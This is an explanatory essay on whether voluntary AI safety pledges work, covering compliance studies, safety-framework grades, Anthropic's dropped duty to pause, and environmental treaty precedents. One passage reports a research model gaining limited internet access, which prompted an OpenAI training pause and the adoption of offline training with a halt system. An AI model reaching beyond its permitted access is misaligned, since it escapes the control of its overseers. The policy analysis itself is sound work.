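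Building a laboratory to test models for dangerous abilities is an example of sinking costs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists investment in test facilities as this kind of signal, and public commitments to test models as a way of tying hands. Money already spent can only help convince a rival that the company prefers to be careful. It does not change whether the company gains by going fast.

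A developer cannot prove that it is cautious simply by spending money on a signal, because an ambitious developer may be willing to spend more. Suppose that without the signal, either type would end up in a race worth 1 to it. Against a careful rival, a cautious developer gets 3 from being careful and 2 from going fast, while an ambitious one gets 4 from going fast. A signal that persuades the rival to be careful is therefore worth 2 to the cautious developer and 3 to the ambitious one, which goes fast anyway.

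The laboratory works as a signal only if it is worth more to a company that means to use it. If it costs 3.5 and a cautious developer recovers 2 by running useful tests there, the developer will accept the net cost of 1.5 to gain 2. The ambitious developer recovers nothing, so it won't spend 3.5 to gain 3. CSET calls this kind of cost reducible and gives investment in more interpretable AI models as an example.

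Very large prizes weaken both kinds of signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. An aggressive government might make the promise, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break it, because the gain would far exceed any loss of reputation. Its leaders or their aims might also change in the meantime. The paper is about states, but companies face the same difficulties on a smaller scale. For example, a company that would lose a reputation worth 2 by breaking a promise has reason to keep it if breaking it would gain 1, but not if it would gain 10.

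### Pledges made to forestall a law

The threat of a law can also act as a penalty before the law exists. A company may make a voluntary promise to prevent or weaken a law, which is called forestalling. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The expected cost is 40, so a risk-neutral company will spend up to 40 on a pledge that removes the threat. If the pledge only reduces the chance to 30%, the company will spend no more than 10 on it.

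Segerson and Miceli (1997) worked out this argument for polluting firms in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. They found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both the firm and the regulator, and a greater chance of legislation generally leads to a larger cut in pollution. If the chance is high enough, the agreement may cut pollution to the best level for society, though this is not guaranteed.

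When a pledge involves several firms, each would like the others to pay for the safeguards. Suppose a bill would impose an expected cost of 40 on each of five companies, and the legislature will drop it if four of them adopt safeguards that cost 30 each. The fifth company saves 30 by staying out. If one of the other four left, the bill would return and that company would face the cost of 40 instead of 30. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, likewise found that part of an industry has a reason to take part despite free-riding. The pledge fails if several companies try to be the one that stays out.

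Whether firms act voluntarily also depends on how easily the public can organise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models firms that first choose how much to clean up voluntarily, and consumers who then decide whether to pay to lobby for a stricter rule. If organising is very expensive, firms can ignore the threat. They may also do nothing if it is very cheap, because they would have to clean up too much to deter consumers from lobbying. Between these extremes, firms clean up enough to prevent the lobbying.

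Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the idea that threats work. Between 1987 and 1992, American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40%, although no rule limited them at the time. States in which more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. But a federal requirement that began in 1987 made firms disclose their releases publicly, while AI companies can withhold much more information.

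Under certain conditions in this model, forestalling regulation leaves both firms and consumers better off than a lobbying fight would, because consumers accept the voluntary clean-up only when it is worth more to them than fighting. That conclusion assumes that firms cannot reverse the clean-up, perhaps because they have built the cleaner process into their factories. An AI company, however, can rewrite its safety framework, and Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

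If a company can back out of its pledge, the threat of legislation has to last after it makes the pledge. Suppose a law would cost the company 100, and the company was willing to spend 40 on a pledge to avoid it. If the bill then fails, and breaking the pledge would bring back only a 10% chance of the law, keeping the pledge is worth only 10, and the company will look for ways to cut the other 30. Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* finds that unenforceable agreements can still do more good than legislation, but only when lobbying of Congress is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator heavily discounts the future.

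### When a pledge prepares for law

A pledge is likely to replace a law if it satisfies legislators while leaving companies free to back out. It is more likely to prepare for one if companies start doing what the law would require. Suppose complying with a proposed law would cost each company 100, and one company has already spent 40 on safeguards the law would require. The law would cost that company another 60, while a rival that had done nothing would pay the full 100. The company then has less reason to oppose the law and may even support it, because its rival could no longer save money by doing nothing. Money spent on something the law would not require has no such effect.

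Like the Carnegie Endowment, Wildeford sees pledges as a trial run for later rules, and cites airlines, whose voluntary safety standards became the basis of federal regulation. But Wildeford doubts there is enough time to do this with AI, since aviation had decades to develop its standards, and a catastrophic AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

A third possibility is that no law was coming anyway. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition has already made stronger ones impossible. The pledge then neither blocks a law nor leads to one. This makes it hard to tell whether a pledge forestalled a law. For example, the AI bill that failed in the Senate on the day the Accord was signed might have failed without the Accord.

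Governments can also make it easier for companies to forestall regulation. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant compare a regulator that can only impose mandatory rules with one that chooses to negotiate a voluntary agreement. They find that self-regulation by the firm improves social welfare in the first case but reduces it in the second. A government that has shown it will settle for another pledge may therefore get less from companies than one that has a bill ready.

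### Whether companies are keeping easy promises

If companies keep most of their promises, the promises may have changed their behaviour, or they may have required very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explained the difference with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, although her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

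Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how much an agreement changes the parties' behaviour from what it would have been without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and either can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a while. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

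They saw this pattern in the history of world trade. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members had used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings and permission to retaliate take effect unless every member objects.

Downs and colleagues were responding to what they called the managerial school, whose leading members included the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. In 1993 the Chayeses argued that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They usually blamed failures on ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and social or economic changes beyond a state's control, so their remedies were clearer rules, technical help, ways to settle disputes, and transparency. They also thought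 that sanctions were costly and tended to fall on weak countries, and that a high chance of discovery could deter cheating even if no punishment followed.

The two sides disagree partly about how often countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument "fizzles" if such dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists suppose. But they cited examples of deliberate cheating, such as European subsidies to oilseed producers and Japanese restrictions on imported beef. Confusion about the rules cannot explain most such cases.

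Each view fits some AI promises. Where companies lack reliable tests for dangerous abilities, better tests will do more good than fines. But a company that understands its promise perfectly may still break it to avoid losing its lead. Promises also vary in depth. The White House promise to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer is shallow, so keeping it reveals little. Seoul's promise to stop development is far deeper, which may help explain why some signatories' frameworks contain no conditions for stopping.

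### Voluntary to join, costly to break

A voluntary pledge can still carry a penalty for those who join and then break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests this arrangement in a simulated race. Pairs of developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at speed 1.5 in the main example, but it risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

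Two unsafe developers progress 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so as a group they are better off being unsafe if the chance of disaster is below one third. Above one third, they would be better off if both were safe, but each still has an incentive to be unsafe until the chance reaches about 78%, because an unsafe developer can beat a safe one to the prize. Rules are needed only when the chance is between one third and about 78%, and regulators may not know the true risk.

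Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both sides agree. Five strategies compete:

- commit, and be safe if the other side also commits;
- do the same, but also punish a partner that cheats;
- commit and then cheat;
- refuse to commit, but be safe anyway;
- refuse to commit, and be openly unsafe.

The first two strategies switch to unsafe development if the other side refuses to commit, so refusing has a downside. Punishment slows a developer that breaks its commitment, and in one version it also slows the developer that imposes it. In another version, an outside institution imposes the punishment.

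Openly unsafe developers dominate when the risk is low. As the risk rises, they give way to developers that commit to safety and punish those that break their commitments, and then to developers that are safe without a commitment. A rule that punishes all unsafe development suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers if punishment is effective and easy to impose. If punishment is hard to impose, unsafe development remains common where safety would be better. Voluntary commitments with sanctions reduce both problems, whether the sanctions come from the other developer or an institution, though some developers still break their commitments when punishment is inefficient.

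These results support binding agreements that companies are free to join, but not pledges without penalties, because commitments in the model work by exposing developers who break them to punishment. The model also includes only the developers' gains and losses. In a disaster, the unsafe developer loses its winnings but nobody outside the race is harmed, so a level of risk that suits the developers could be far too high for everyone else. Even in the version with an outside institution, a developer that openly refuses to commit goes unpunished, however dangerous its work is.

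## How far AI companies have kept their promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives the most recent grades for AI companies' safety work. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, four companies' grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen.

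The Future of Life Institute's index mostly covers general safety practice, but it also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. These four companies also received the highest grades. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had less to withdraw because they had not published full safety frameworks.

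The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four companies didn't answer the questionnaire, so the reviewers had less information. Mistral, one of the four, objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. These caveats don't affect the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of the companies' policies.

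### Evidence on the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

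A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

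Scores also varied widely between promises. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but this figure flatters them, because half of them made no audio or image models and most of these received full marks automatically. They averaged 35% on red-teaming and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Protection of model weights came last at 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, because one of its tables credits Palantir with full marks. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that no company received full marks.)

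A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have kept its promise without disclosing it, and only the promise on public reporting required it to publish anything. This matters most for model weights, since describing how they are protected could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this point but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

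High scores don't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because the study has no scores from before the commitments and no comparison group of similar companies that signed nothing. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, for example, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Early signatories scored higher, but the researchers suspect that those companies' existing practices were already closer to the promises.

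Some of the disagreement between the two scorers came from the wording of the commitments. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The text doesn't say whether protecting children means working with these organisations, allowing exploitation to be detected, or both. Two researchers applying the same rubric disagreed on one judgement in four, so a court would have trouble enforcing the text as it stands.

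### Which companies published frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it had a deadline, the French summit of February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that had published one by late 2025 and names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list.

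Some of the twelve companies would have had a framework without the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its first policy before the Seoul summit, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of that policy. xAI published a draft in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and a final version in August 2025.

Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, more than two years after promising one. These are among the clearest broken promises on record, because outsiders can see that the documents are missing. Mistral nonetheless later signed the Paris Call in November.

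### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI also graded the twelve published frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them, and divides responsibility for this work among its staff and board. Firm wording scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

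Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33% and G42's at 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's. The median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. No framework came close to the standard of older industries, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, so the newness of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

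The table sets these scores beside the other two sets of grades.

| Company | Public evidence on White House promises, to end of 2024 | Content of safety framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
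| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The second and third columns measure different things against different standards, so Microsoft's drop from 73% to 18% doesn't mean it got worse. The two scores suggest that a company can show it has done most of what it promised the White House and still have a framework that commits it to little.

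Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks on their contents, so a company could score well even if it set a threshold too high to catch anything or ignored a commitment. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which is why the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is partly a legal one.

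Companies can also change a framework after it becomes inconvenient. xAI's February 2025 draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded those for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer. An earlier version set a threshold for AI that accelerated AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the next version refers only to "historical rates".

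Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect lessons learned, or may affect only what a company publishes. Neither company gave clear reasons for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either possibility applies.

### Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic made the best-documented change of this kind. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment applied whether or not the company's rivals paused.

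Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. In 2024, the company reported several small lapses in the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late, and extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, it activated the policy's third level of safeguards, but also narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

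Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the duty to pause with two lists of safeguards. The first covers what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the safeguards on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

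The difference between the lists is largest for the most capable models. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list for the same threshold contains ambitious security research projects, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published findings. Anthropic could complete everything on its own list and still be unable to make the argument on the industry list.

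Version 3.0 also added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company's models are, what safeguards it has, and where those safeguards fall short of the industry list. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, although none of Anthropic's models required this when the policy came out. The new policy requires the company to disclose more than the old one did, but restricts it less.

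### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In the two-developer game, this is the outcome where the careful player gets nothing. Anthropic conceded that the situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

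The company also argued that its thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results were a weak argument for action.

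Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels also seemed to be more than any single company could achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

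### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, recalls AI companies insisting that "a promise is a promise" and says that all of them, including Anthropic, have now broken theirs. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, expects companies to withdraw more promises over time. The index's reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts, and the report recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

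Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". It says it could have kept the old structure and complied easily by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Stelling and colleagues give the company some credit for explaining its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do.

The old promise was also less firm than some critics suggest. Under version 2.2, the last before the change, Anthropic could consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

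Anthropic followed its procedure for revising the policy, so it probably did not break the policy's terms. But it withdrew the commitment before keeping it became burdensome. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do matters most when rivals refuse to pause, and Anthropic cited that situation as its reason for withdrawing. The change is also in tension with the Seoul promise to stop development, which makes no exception for rivals, although the signatories kept the right to revise their approach.

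Anthropic concedes in its policy that a company's own rules are not enough. It writes that the best way to carry out the industry list is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

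In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team seeking weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, a model crosses it only if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. None of these revisions restored the duty to pause.

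### Clauses about competitors

Other companies' frameworks also make safeguards depend on what rivals do. The table draws on the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, the text of Anthropic's policy, and what Nong told Krishan.

| Framework | How competitors affect it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The company might lower its safeguards if competitors lack equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards | The company has made some commitments that apply only if it is confident other relevant developers are doing the same |
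| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The company can justify releasing a model by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models |
| Meta | A threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat |
| OpenAI | The company has attached conditions to pausing that resemble Anthropic's |

Google DeepMind's previous framework had no such provision. Nong told Krishan that Google DeepMind and Meta had also completely dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

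The case for these clauses is that a fixed threshold may hold back a careful company without making anyone safer. If a rival already offers a model with a dangerous ability, withholding a second model with the same ability does little good. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put developers at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Standards can fall a little at a time. Suppose the riskiest model on the market has a risk score of 1, and three companies each allow themselves to release a model one point riskier than the riskiest already available. The first company releases a model at 2, the second at 3 and the third at 4, and then the first releases another at 5. The highest score has risen fivefold in four releases, although no company raised it by more than one point at a time. Each company also judges for itself how risky its rivals'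 models are, usually without access to their internal tests.

A clause that makes a company more careful when its rivals are careful works differently from one that lets it relax when they are careless. In simulations by Han and colleagues, developers did well when they promised to be safe only if the other side promised too, provided that cheating was punished. Anthropic's newer commitments resemble that strategy, but nobody outside the companies can certify that the others are keeping their commitments or punish one that isn't. Krishan reports a similar complaint that the companies' recent calls for a coordinated pause specify no trigger or adjudicator, and that no company is willing to go first.

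### Pauses that no law required

Companies have nonetheless stopped some work to their own disadvantage. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating the company's most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

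Anthropic acted without an incident prompting it to. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

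These decisions suggest that companies will sometimes give up time in the race without a law requiring it. They are also stronger evidence of commitment than a published framework, because the company loses weeks of training.

The delay may still have little effect on the race. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals are free to keep training. The estimate covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, not any benefit from the security and alignment work Anthropic does in the meantime.

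Anthropic announced its delay nine months after it gave up the duty to pause. Under the earlier policy, rivals and regulators knew in advance what would make the company stop, at least on paper. Now they learn of a pause when Anthropic announces it, and the company alone decides when it has done enough to resume.

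## Precision: how environmental pledges became rules with numbers

A promise to pause is imprecise if the company making it decides when to pause and when to resume, because outsiders can't tell exactly what the company must do or by when. Many environmental pledges also started out imprecise. Some later gained numbers and deadlines and became law, while others stayed vague for decades.

### Ozone: a treaty that left room for numbers

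In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Eleven years later, on 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which obliged them to take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research. It set no limit on CFCs or any other chemical, but it provided for later protocols that could add limits.

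Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over their Antarctic station was about a third thinner each October than it had been in earlier decades. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but governments went on to negotiate limits. Lawyers prepared the structure of the text, and politicians settled the amounts separately. According to a footnote in a 1987 draft from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, its Executive Director inserted all the figures after informal talks in Brussels that June.

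Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. UNEP's *Article 2*, a copy of the protocol's original control clause, gives the schedule for the five main CFCs. Each country had to cap its consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, the seventh month after the protocol took effect, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production, with a small allowance for supplying developing countries. Developing countries with low consumption could delay their own cuts by ten years.

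The limits applied to a weighted total. Negotiators weighted each chemical by the damage a kilogram does to ozone compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-113, a solvent, counted as 0.8. A country that used 100 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-113 in 1986 had a level of 180, and from July 1998 it could use no more than 90. It could start by cutting whichever chemical was cheaper to replace. The weights gave every country the same unit and prevented chemical companies from escaping the limit by switching from one listed CFC to another.

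The protocol also made its limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Parties could deepen the cuts by a two-thirds vote if that majority represented at least half of consumption, and the decision bound countries that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

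| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries, as a share of 1986 consumption |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from January 1995, 15% from January 1997, zero from January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from January 1994, zero from January 1996 |

In London, governments also added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. In Copenhagen, they added limits on HCFCs, which many companies were using as less harmful substitutes for CFCs.

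### Why the ozone limits tightened

New scientific findings explain part of the change. Within weeks of the Montreal signing, research flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. In March 1988, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere. The protocol required regular scientific assessments, so new findings reached the people who could change the figures.

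In 1975, DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, published advertisements promising to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. This was an if-then commitment like those AI companies now make, and DuPont itself judged the evidence. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three senators who had asked about the promise that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel reported eleven days later, and later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

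Substitutes made that decision easier. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives to CFCs around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, because they would cost customers several times as much and few would buy them voluntarily. A binding limit created a market for them. DuPont had backed international limits in 1986, a year before Montreal, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales. It is hard to say how much the science motivated the company and how much the expected sales of substitutes did, but both were reasons to support a binding limit.

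The protocol used trade measures to discourage countries from staying out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs came later. A country that refused to join could still make CFCs but would lose many of its customers. In the two-developer game, this is like reducing the payoff from going fast while the other developer is careful.

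The Montreal Protocol's first target, a 50% cut, was far too weak to save the ozone layer. It still mattered because it gave governments a baseline, a unit and a voting rule, which they used to turn the cut into a ban within five years.

### Chemicals trade: ten years of practice before the treaty

Rules on the trade in hazardous chemicals became precise by specifying who had to answer whom and how soon, rather than by setting a quantity.

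In the 1980s, companies were exporting pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries that could not assess them. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization issued a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme issued guidelines on chemicals in trade in 1987. In 1989, both added a procedure called prior informed consent. A government would receive a summary of a listed chemical's risks and decide whether to accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to respect its decision.

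The procedure had no legal force, but it gave governments practice in naming officials to handle requests and circulating their decisions, and they learned which steps caused delays. The European Community made the procedure binding on its exporters in 1992. That year, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro called for a binding worldwide version by 2000, and formal negotiations started in 1996.

Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998, with 27 chemicals on its first list. The treaty kept the existing procedure and added deadlines. An importing country has nine months to answer after receiving the risk summary, and an exporting country then has six months to make its companies comply with that answer. Governments applied the revised procedure voluntarily while they waited for the required fifty ratifications, so they had years of experience with it when the treaty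 took effect on 24 February 2004.

The Carnegie Endowment hopes that voluntary if-then commitments will give AI regulators the same kind of practice. The chemicals case suggests that participants need to practice the same procedure, as governments did before the Rotterdam Convention, but AI companies are trying out a dozen different ones.

Rotterdam's precise rules apply only to listed chemicals, and adding a chemical requires consensus, a weakness that Montreal avoided. Since 2006, a few countries have repeatedly kept chrysotile asbestos off the list, although the treaty's scientific committee recommended adding it.

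### The carmakers' 140 grams

In July 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that the average new car its members sold in the European Union would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission accepted the offer in a formal recommendation and said it would propose a law if the carmakers failed or made too little progress. Such a threat gives companies a reason to try to forestall a law with a voluntary pledge.

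The association also set an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and its members met it. But their average had fallen only from about 185 grams in 1995 to 161 in 2004, or less than three grams a year. To reach 140 by 2008, they needed to cut more than five grams a year. Anyone could calculate this because an EU decision of 2000 required governments to collect emissions data on new cars. In February 2007, the Commission concluded that the carmakers would miss the target and announced that it would propose a law. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 grams.

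The carmakers blamed safety rules that added weight and customers who wanted larger cars. They may have been partly right, but that didn't change the figure, and nobody disputed whether they had kept the promise. By contrast, two researchers scoring the White House AI commitments disagreed on one judgement in four.

The EU adopted Regulation 443/2009 on 23 April 2009. Legislators kept the pledge's unit, its laboratory test and its use of averages, and changed most of the rest. The pledge had covered the industry as a whole, so no single company had broken it. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own limit in grams, based on the average mass of its cars:

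limit = 130 + 0.0457 × (average mass in kilograms − 1,372)

A company whose cars averaged 1,572 kilograms could therefore emit about 139 grams per kilometre. The rule covered 65% of each company's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. Until 2018, a company that exceeded its limit paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. Exceeding the limit by five grams cost €235 per car, or €235 million for a company that sold a million cars.

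The average fell to just under 120 grams by 2015, well below the 130-gram target, but much of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. Carmakers learned to prepare cars for the test, and the gap between test results and fuel use on the road grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s. With a 40% gap, a car that tests at 120 grams emits 168 on the road. A numerical target makes it clear when a company has missed it, but also gives the company a reason to improve its test results instead of its actual performance.

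### Forests: no number and no treaty

At the Rio meeting of 1992, some industrialised countries wanted a binding forest convention. Many developing countries, with Malaysia and India among the most vocal, objected that it would restrict how they used their own land when richer countries had already cleared much of theirs. The countries instead adopted the Forest Principles, whose title states that they are not legally binding.

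The principles affirm that states have a sovereign right to use their forests and encourage states to manage them sustainably. Because the principles set no area to protect, no maximum rate of clearing and no deadline, a government could lose half its forest and still argue that it was following them.

Governments have still not agreed on a forest treaty. Two UN panels discussed forests from 1995 to 2000, and a permanent forum replaced them. In 2007, governments adopted another explicitly non-legally binding instrument. A 2017 UN plan finally included a numerical target, to increase the world's forest area by 3% by 2030, but countries decide for themselves what to contribute.

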